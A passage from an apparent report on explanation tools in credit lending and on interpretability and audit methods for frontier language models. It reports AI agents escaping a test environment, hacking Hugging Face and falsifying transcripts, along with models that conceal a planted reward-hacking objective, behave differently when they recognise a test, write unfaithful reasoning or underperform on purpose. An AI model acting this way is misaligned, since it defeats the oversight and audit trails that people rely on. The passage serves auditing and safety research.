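The tools often disagreed about an individual applicant, even when they did well in both tests. Two signed SHAP responses shared an average of 2.4 of their four features on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Two LIME responses shared an average of only 0.3 on the complex models.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. A model with 652 features may have separate features for mortgage arrears of 30, 60 and 90 days, and a lender could describe all three as mortgage arrears on a notice. Blattner and colleagues therefore grouped the features in several ways and measured agreement again. They conclude that grouping resolves most of the disagreement among the better tools, but their figures support this only for the coarsest grouping, by four types of loan product. Agreement between signed SHAP responses then rises to 3.1 out of four.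 Grouping by 14 kinds of information, such as credit utilisation or account age, is much closer to the reasons a lender would put on a notice, but it raises agreement only to 2.25.

The coarse grouping is also a poor measure of quality, because with so few groups, tools can agree without being right. On the complex models, the average pair of tools agreed on 3.5 features under this grouping, more than the average pair of SHAP tools, even though the average across all tools includes those that did worst in the other tests.

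The choice of model also affected the explanations. When the same signed SHAP tool explained the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, only 30% of the listed features were the same. The two models may rely on different features, so this isn't necessarily an error. But two lenders with equally good tools could give the same person mostly different reasons.

### Whether following the advice would win approval

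US notices don't have to tell people how to get approved, but many applicants will read them that way. Blattner and colleagues therefore asked vendors for a separate list of changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. They told the vendors which features could change in a year and how much they typically changed. They then entered the changes and reran the models.

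| | Average number of changes suggested | Average share approved | Tool with the most approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 100% approved, 4 changes |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 98% approved, 235 changes |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 73% approved, 538 changes |

No applicant could act on a list of 235 changes. With the logistic regression, four changes per applicant were enough to get everyone approved, but these were not realistic either, because 52% of them were larger than any the team had observed over a year. The least successful tool for XGBoost also kept to four changes per person, but it got only 7% of applicants approved.

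The advice also overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. For the complex models, the typical applicant's list of reasons and list of advice shared one feature, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. A single list probably won't serve both purposes, so a lender that wants to give both reasons and advice should produce them separately.

These results describe the behaviour of models rather than people. Someone who pays off a credit card with a personal loan improves one feature and worsens another, and the vendors had no information about which features tend to change together. The approval rates could therefore be too high or too low. The Apple Card programme involved real people, but it came with a promise of approval, so it can't show whether ordinary reasons for refusal would have helped. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to follow refused applicants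 who acted on their notices.

### What the tools offered validators

SHAP was more useful to validators, who want to know what drives a model's output overall. Blattner and colleagues used each tool to list the ten most important features of each model, changed those features for every applicant, and compared the effect with that of changing random features and closely correlated features. Across three models, 14 of 16 SHAP lists beat both benchmarks. The two failures were on XGBoost, even though lenders might have expected SHAP to do especially well there because Tree SHAP is designed for tree models.

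Grouping also worked better here than for individual refusals. Two SHAP lists for a complex model shared on average only 2.7 of ten features, but 8.0 after the team grouped features by type of information.

The lists were less helpful for explaining why a model's performance got worse. When the researchers tested the models on people who had applied for cards in 2010 and 2015, accuracy fell slightly. To measure how much of this fall each list explained, they resampled the original applicants so that the ten listed features had the same distribution as in the other years. For the complex models, resampling with the SHAP lists reproduced about a quarter of the fall, while using lists based on how feature importance had changed between the two datasets reproduced 71%. A validator investigating a decline would therefore do better to compare explanations from both periods than to rely on the original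 one.

Knowing what drives a model's output also did not help much in fixing the model. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), an earlier paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues examined vendors' suggestions for making the models less discriminatory. Dropping the features that contributed most to disparities between groups did not make the models fairer, and it often made them much less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models worked better.

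### How practitioners choose between explanations

Vendors and lenders regularly run into conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees said explanations disagreed when they had different top features, or gave the features a different order or sign. They didn't mind differences in the numbers alone, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted against the applicant in one explanation and in the applicant's favour in another.

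Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into measures. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations, $E_a$ and $E_b$, have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. The team applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. Its datasets included COMPAS, with seven features, and German Credit, a widely used set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, and at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. On COMPAS, the team compared the top five of the seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. High feature agreement on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree.

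The researchers then showed about 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations of a neural network trained on COMPAS data and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP about two-thirds of the time. The study was small and did not involve loans, but the finding is worrying for lenders. If a bank's analyst always goes with SHAP, the bank's reasons will look consistent without anyone finding out whether they are right.

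*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), some of whose authors had worked at Arthur, proposes a different solution, which is to train the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This could make a model easier to explain, but agreement between two methods doesn't establish that either is faithful to the model, so a lender would still have to test the reasons.

### Stability in newer studies

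Research from 2025 and 2026 has focused on whether explanations stay the same when they should. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure stability.

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores the stability of explanations for four tree-based models on German Credit, with higher scores meaning greater stability. LIME scored 0.79 on a random forest but only 0.64 on LightGBM, another kind of tree ensemble, and it scored lower than SHAP on all four models. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) uses a different measure on the same dataset and ranks LIME as the most stable method. It also reports that LIME and SHAP shared only six of their ten most important features.

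SHAP does not always do well either. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) examines a neural network on two financial datasets, one of them about home equity credit lines. LIME and SHAP both scored below 0.50 on the paper's robustness scale, which it treats as a sign of high instability. DeepLIFT, which traces contributions back through a network's layers, scored much higher. However, DeepLIFT requires access to the network's internals, which lenders lack for many models bought from vendors.

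*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks, but the ranks of those in between varied considerably. The paper advises lenders to be careful about giving customers a reason based on a variable whose rank is unstable. That advice suits a validator better than a lender, because a lender's notice to a customer must reflect the model it used.

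Instability is a useful warning sign. If a lender runs LIME twice on the same applicant and model and gets different reasons, at least one list is unreliable. But stable reasons can still be wrong. For example, a tool that gave "credit utilisation" as the main reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable, but its explanations would often be incorrect.

### Zest AI and the makers of interpretable models

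Some companies also have a commercial interest in the argument over explanation tools. Zest AI sells machine learning models to lenders and needs them to believe that Shapley values produce lawful reasons. FICO, which sells credit scores and scoring software, has an interest in models that lenders can explain more directly. Fiddler's *FinRegLab 2022*, a page about a panel on this subject, lists executives from four companies that had products to sell, including FICO's chief analytics officer, Scott Zoldi. The others were from Stratyfy, Fiddler and Arthur.

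Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain machine learning decisions. It rejects LIME because LIME approximates the model, and removing one variable at a time because that ignores interactions between variables. It also criticizes interpretable models, naming Zoldi and Agus Sudjianto among their advocates. According to Zest AI, even a simple credit model has dozens of features, nobody works out the reasons for its decisions by hand, and a large weight means little unless one knows how much the feature varies between applicants.

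The paper describes scorecards fairly but misses the main argument for them, which is that their reasons are exact once the lender has chosen a comparison group. Zest AI is right that it doesn't need to fit a second model to explain an ensemble of trees, but an exact calculation can still use the wrong reference population. The paper also says the CFPB criticised explanations that approximate models, but the agency's 2022 circular instead required lenders to validate them.

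Zest AI, which took part in the FinRegLab study, relies on it to claim that no other approach beat the Shapley-based ones. That is true of the neighbour test, but a LIME response came first in the change test on the logistic regression.

#### Zest AI's own experiment

Zest AI also tested its reasons on one of its own underwriting models. In its example, the model gives an applicant called Marie a 58% risk of default, and the leading reason is recent delinquencies. The tester replaces all three of her delinquency variables with values from approved borrowers and scores her again. Her risk falls to 27%, and delinquencies are no longer the leading reason. The tester repeats this with other approved borrowers' values and averages the results. The reason counts as valid if the score consistently improves and the reason drops out of the top five.

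For the eight reasons in the published results, scores improved by 15% to 53% on average, and the reasons fell by 5 to 16 places. Because applicants see reasons rather than variables, it is useful that this design changes all the variables behind a reason together. FinRegLab's tests of individual features could not do that.

The results are still weak evidence. The paper doesn't give the number of applicants or compare the method with a rival or with randomly chosen reasons. Replacing almost any of a refused applicant's details with those of approved borrowers would probably improve the score, so randomly chosen reasons might also produce a 15% improvement. The fall in rank is partly circular, because the same Shapley method produces both rankings. If that method compares applicants with approved borrowers, giving Marie an approved borrower's delinquency record will tend to shrink the contribution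 of delinquencies automatically.

The averages also hide individual mistakes. "Credit history" could be the right reason for most applicants who received it and wrong for hundreds of others. The test covers only the listed reasons, so it can't show whether the lender left out a more important one.

The experiment is worth repeating with these gaps filled. A lender could run it on every refused applicant, also replace the variables behind unlisted reasons, and report how often an unlisted reason had a larger effect. Someone other than the vendor should do this, because earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues shows that a model's owner can manipulate explanations of it.

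### How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Zest AI argues that more interpretable models are almost always significantly less accurate, which leads to more bad loans or fewer good ones. It reports that lenders who switched to machine learning often approved 40% more Black and Hispanic borrowers without taking on more risk. But this compares its models with whatever those lenders used before, which may have been far from the best interpretable model available.

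The FinRegLab figures allow a better comparison. They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
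| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Six models built by vendors | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 |

XGBoost correctly ordered about five more pairs in every hundred than the logistic regression did. Some of that advantage could come from its 608 extra features rather than its more complex form. When the small, opaque neural network used the same 44 features as the logistic regression, it was less accurate, although the team had not tuned it extensively.

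One of the vendors' models used only 20 features and a proprietary method meant to make it easier to interpret. Another was an XGBoost model with constraints that fixed the direction in which most features could move the score. Blattner and colleagues do not reveal which accuracy score belongs to which model, but the lowest was 0.844, so both models beat the logistic regression and scored at most 0.027 below the best model. This suggests that lenders can get much of the accuracy of complex models with far fewer features or with tighter constraints. It doesn't prove that readable models match opaque ones, because a vendor's claim that its method is interpretable needs checking and a constrained XGBoost model is still opaque.

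A newer review, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that tree ensembles predict credit risk better than neural networks, and that their advantage over logistic regression is "material but not overwhelming". Even a small advantage could be worth a lot of money to a large lender.

### What each kind of test can show

The auto lenders whom CFPB examiners told to validate their reasons could have combined several of these designs, since each detects different mistakes.

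A lender needs to know the right answers to measure how often its explanation tool is wrong. It could write its own scoring formula, apply it to real applicants' records to preserve the usual correlations, and have the tool explain the resulting refusals. If the records include a feature that the formula ignores but that is closely correlated with one it uses, any notice that lists the ignored feature is definitely wrong. If the formula contains interactions, the lender knows which features count but still needs a convention to rank them. Good results on the lender's formula also may not carry over to a model that behaves quite differently.

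Tests on the real model avoid that last problem, but there is no known correct explanation to compare the results against. The neighbour test can show that a list leaves out something important, and the change test can show that a listed feature barely matters. Both tests need random and correlated features as benchmarks. The lender should report the share of applicants who fail each test as well as an average, and have staff review those cases before it sends the notices. It should also check a sample of finished notices, as the Earnest case showed.

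Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between explanations, but the popularity of Kernel SHAP is not evidence that its explanations were correct. Researchers would have to follow applicants after a refusal to learn whether notices help them. Lenders already hold some of the necessary records, and could compare people who reapplied after improving a listed factor with people who reapplied after improving something else, adjusting for how close each group was to approval the first time.

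## How closely surrogates match frontier models

A lender can test an explanation tool by writing its own scoring formula and checking whether the tool recovers it. Nobody can write a formula for everything a large language model does, so researchers instead measure how closely an explanation reproduces the model, or interfere with the model and check whether it reacts as the explanation predicts.

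A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. The intermediate numbers are called activations. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs, but most tools for explaining language models need the activations. Only some of these tools are surrogates.

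| Tool | What it does | Is it a surrogate? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites activations as a short list of active features | Yes, for the activations at one point in the model |
| Replacement model | Puts more readable parts in place of the MLPs | Yes, for much of the computation |
| Activation-to-text tool | Describes activations in words | Yes, if a second network can rebuild the activations from the words |
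| Written reasoning | Sets out steps before the answer | No, the model itself writes it, though people use it as an explanation |
| Probe | Predicts one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from activations | No, it doesn't imitate the model |
| Direct intervention | Changes activations and records what the model does | No, the model itself responds |

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate the concepts. It converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of "features", almost all of them zero for any given token, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training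 rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once. Researchers label each feature largely by reading the passages that activate it most.

Researchers can measure fidelity by replacing a model's real activations with the rebuilt ones and seeing how much worse it predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated by extrapolation that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. A common way of reporting fidelity can hide a drop this large. Suppose a model's prediction error, or loss, is 2.0, and rises to 12.0 if someone deletes the activations and to 2.5 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder has "recovered" 95% of the loss, but that figure is high only because a model with deleted activations is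 such a weak baseline. An increase from 2.0 to 2.5 can still undo a great deal of training.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing more complex methods only when the simple ones fail.

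Convincing labels are also weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. A validator could start by running the same tool on an untrained copy of the model. If the results look just as convincing, the tool's findings on the trained model are weak evidence of what that model learned.

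Some researchers now hope to do without the surrogate. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the interpretability company Goodfire argues neurons are more readable than people assumed. Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the remaining neurons are readable, this would come closer to Rudin's advice to use models that people can read directly. But Bushnaq's warning about small increases in loss applies here too, and it's unclear whether the result holds for leading developers' unpublished designs.

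### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model but not how the model gets from one point to the next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to describe these steps as well.

1. They train a "cross-layer transcoder" to predict the output of every MLP in the model from sparse features. A feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones.
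2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and leave the attention components alone. The result is the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, they fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model and add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong. They call this the local replacement model.
4. They draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the prompt's tokens and the active features influenced one another and the output.
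5. They prune the graph, typically removing about nine-tenths of its nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

If $y^{\ell}$ is the real output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, the transcoder's version is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activity in layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the weights with which those features write to layer $\ell$. Training minimises the sum of $\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2$ over all layers, plus a penalty for using many features.

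The largest replacement model for a small 18-layer research model had the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts where the original's top token was wrong or had a probability of at least 80%, so the easiest cases were missing. The match rate is far above chance, but a surrogate that differs from the original half the time can't serve as a general stand-in for it. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

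The corrections in step 3 close this gap for one prompt. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the local replacement model adds 2. Its outputs then match the original's exactly. This would happen however bad the transcoder was, so perfect fidelity here is no evidence that the explanation is right. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence later steps but are unexplained. In one sample graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt through features.

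#### Testing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by changing features inside the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to complete "36+59=" using parallel paths, with one finding the last digit and others estimating the size of the total. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that a separate path handled the last digit, but it didn't support exact predictions.

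In a broader test, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These results give an auditor more reason to trust a claim about neighbouring steps than an explanation that spans the whole model.

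Some graphs leave out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because of features marking B as the correct answer's letter, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention component, which the method takes as given. In another case, the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This seriously limits the method's use in safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

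The graphs give satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method. The published case studies are a poor guide to how often the method works, because Ameisen and colleagues chose cases where its failure to account for attention mattered little. Outsiders can at least check the method on other models, using tools for open models that Anthropic released in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, have since collaborated on replications and extensions, which Neuronpedia has published.

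### Probes and direct interventions

To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers label requests as harmful or harmless, collect a model's activations on them, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. They can then measure its accuracy on new requests. A probe detects only the information its designer thought to look for. If it is accurate, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Relman Colfax's predictions of the ages of Upstart's applicants had the same limit.

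An intervention can show whether the model uses the information. In steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to the model's activations and let it continue. To get a pattern for "this is a test", for example, they can take the activations on a prompt that says the model is being tested and subtract those on a similar prompt that doesn't say this. The model itself produces the result, so there is no surrogate to check for fidelity.

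But interventions can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, much as SHAP can score loan applicants who could not exist. Ameisen and colleagues often set features to the opposite of their real value, changed several at once and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. Such results can confirm that a feature matters but probably exaggerate how much. Researchers also need some idea of what to change, and they often get it from a surrogate.

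### Turning activations into text

The biggest advance of 2026 was a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also at Anthropic, use two modified copies of the model they want to explain. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The team trains both together, rewarding descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding. They measure fidelity as

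$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt version and $\bar h$ the average activation. FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained", and it works like the R² used for credit surrogates. It rose from 0.3–0.4 at the start of joint training to 0.6–0.8 at the end. The tool for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller models but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information, so FVE is a poor way to compare tools for different models.

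A high FVE shows that a description contains information about the activation, but the two copies could in principle convey that information through a private code rather than the plain meaning of the words. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning.

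Many statements in the descriptions are still false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. But they could check only statements about the input text. Auditors care more about claims about the model's internal processing, and nobody can check those against a transcript.

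#### Tests of faithfulness

The team tested some of these descriptions by intervening on the model. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. When the team instead replaced the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the model's behaviour did not change. The description therefore captured something the model used, but far from perfectly.

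A stronger result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence because they could have checked the training data and found no such fault.

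Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also measures "evaluation awareness", meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. This matters because a model might behave better in a test than in real use. A transcript counted as showing awareness if any of the descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned a test in writing, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It was below 1% on ordinary conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website.

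Nobody knows the true rates, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model toward the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although some differences were within the noise. These checks support using the measure to compare one test with another, but they don't show that the model suspected a test on exactly 26% of the SWE-bench problems. In a test involving blackmail, the tool detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens tended to miss the short passage where it did so.

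The method also requires a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so running the tool on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and AI agents often produce much longer ones.

Related tools answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that rewording a question could change their scores by about 10%, and that the tools sometimes made up answers. These tools can guess an answer from a leading question, so an unprompted description is usually better evidence.

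The Jacobian lens takes less compute. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect later computation, then averages the results over many positions in the text. The result is in effect a linear surrogate for the rest of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses, though they call the results preliminary.

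### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it without access to the model's activations, which makes it the easiest explanation to get. The main question is whether it includes the factors that led to the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint was a real cause, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. As with a lender's own scoring formula, they know at least part of the right explanation in advance. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Turpin and colleagues used superficial cues this way in 2023 and found that models could invent other justifications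 for the answers the cues produced. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a later study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without such training. That study used only hints about the user's opinion, on one set of multiple-choice questions, so its results may not apply to other influences.

Another approach is to edit the model's written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut it short or inserted mistakes, and found models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests the models didn't always depend on what they had written, though a model can notice a mistake and recover from it.

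Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints or edits. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another and also when asked the reverse, giving a different justification each time. Models that reason at length did better here too, but were not entirely faithful.

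All of these tests compare one output with another, so consistent reasoning could still leave out a factor that mattered, just as a lender's notice can list true reasons and omit the main one. *Lie to Me* therefore separates faithfulness from "monitorability", which is lower when a model leaves key factors out of its reasoning, even if the reasoning appears faithful. Monitorability differs sharply between model families. A model may also include something in its long reasoning but leave it out of its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap in open models.

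Investigators have already had to rely on written reasoning after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. Henry found no mention of interpretability or activations in METR's 91-page report. Even when written reasoning is an incomplete explanation, it can still be a useful warning. OpenAI reported that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would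 have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

Written reasoning may become a less useful surrogate as models improve. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

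### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can test whether interpretability helps auditors by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it. Unlike in a real audit, the researchers know the right answer and can check the auditors' findings against it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had built to test auditing methods. They had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. To succeed, an auditor had to find the objective behind the odd behaviour, which was to exploit what the model had learned about errors in reward models.

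The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the activation-to-text tool and no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setting. Their features picked out individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. In an earlier version of the experiment, autoencoders had helped only if their own training data included the invented documents, so they may have worked mostly as a way of searching that data.

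The new tool also raised success rates when the auditor could search all the training data. But when the auditor had only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, a plain search worked well and the tool didn't improve on it. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found, but mainly helped connect behaviours the auditor had already noticed.

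An auditor can improve on a success rate of 12% to 15% by trying more than once. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 72% to 80%, compared with at most 26% without the tool. The auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need some other way to recognise the right one.

The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the researchers knew from earlier work which layer contained the relevant information. Tools trained on a later layer did not reveal the reward-model objective. The researchers also adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change makes it difficult to compare the results with earlier ones. The experiment involved only one planted objective in a fairly old model, so the success rate could be quite different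 for an objective that arose by accident.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audits can catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company. That is a useful minimum, but a model that conceals its aims would be harder to catch.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an earlier essay on interpretability that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track to understanding models from the inside, though AI itself was advancing very quickly.

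Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 is more modest. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes safety work that could be useful immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey also considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may become less dependable.

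Anthropic has used its activation-to-text tool in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But the tool's explanations can be wrong, so the researchers try to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them. The tool is also too expensive to monitor a model at large scale during training.

The change in priorities makes sense given the results. A monitor that flags suspicious transcripts for people to review doesn't need to explain each one correctly, just as a bank's validator can learn from a surrogate that gives some applicants the wrong reasons. But the monitor does need known rates of missed problems and false alarms, which FVE and top-token agreement don't provide. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's update, that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood and that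 some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

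## Judging interpretability evidence in a frontier AI audit

In a frontier AI audit, people outside the development team assess a developer's claims about its most capable models. Some of those claims now rest partly on interpretability evidence, such as attribution graphs or written descriptions of a model's activations. Auditors have little official help in judging this evidence. US bank supervisors' April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, and the rules for frontier models focus on how a model behaves in tests.

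### Evaluation methods in the EU code

The most detailed of these rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter is for developers whose models could cause large-scale harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models. Signing the code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's powers to request information, examine models and order recalls start on 2 August 2026.

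Developers that sign the code agree to evaluate their models for several risks, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code's examples of suitable methods are question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model), studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, simulations, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw. Interpretability is not among these examples. A developer may add interpretability evidence but can comply without it.

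The code addresses interpretability in its quality standard. Evaluations need internal validity, meaning that their results are accurate in the test setting, and a developer can help to demonstrate this with "transparency-increasing techniques". The code's only example is written reasoning that evaluators can read and that is representative of the model's "inner workings". This in effect requires the reasoning to be faithful, but the code contains no test for that. Given the experiments with planted hints, an auditor should not assume that the reasoning is faithful.

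The code also lists a lack of explainability among possible sources of risk. Developers have to tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, about important changes in the risks, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. They also agree to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. Interpretability tools could help with this, but the code's examples are techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and more computing power.

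### What outside evaluators can see

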